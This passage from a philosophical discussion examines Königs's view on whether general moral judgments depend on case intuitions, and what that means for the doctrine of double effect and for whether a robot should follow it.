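Königs also considers whether general judgments depend on intuitions about cases. Perhaps we believe that hair colour is morally irrelevant only because it has never seemed to matter in any particular case. If all general judgments arose this way, we could not discard the cases and keep the principles. This is a serious problem for a defence of double effect that depends on bomber and trolley cases, but less so for Quinn's, which also appeals to the idea that people are not available for others to use.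 Königs acknowledges that ethicists disagree about double effect at the general level too, so setting the trolley cases aside would not settle whether a robot should follow it.
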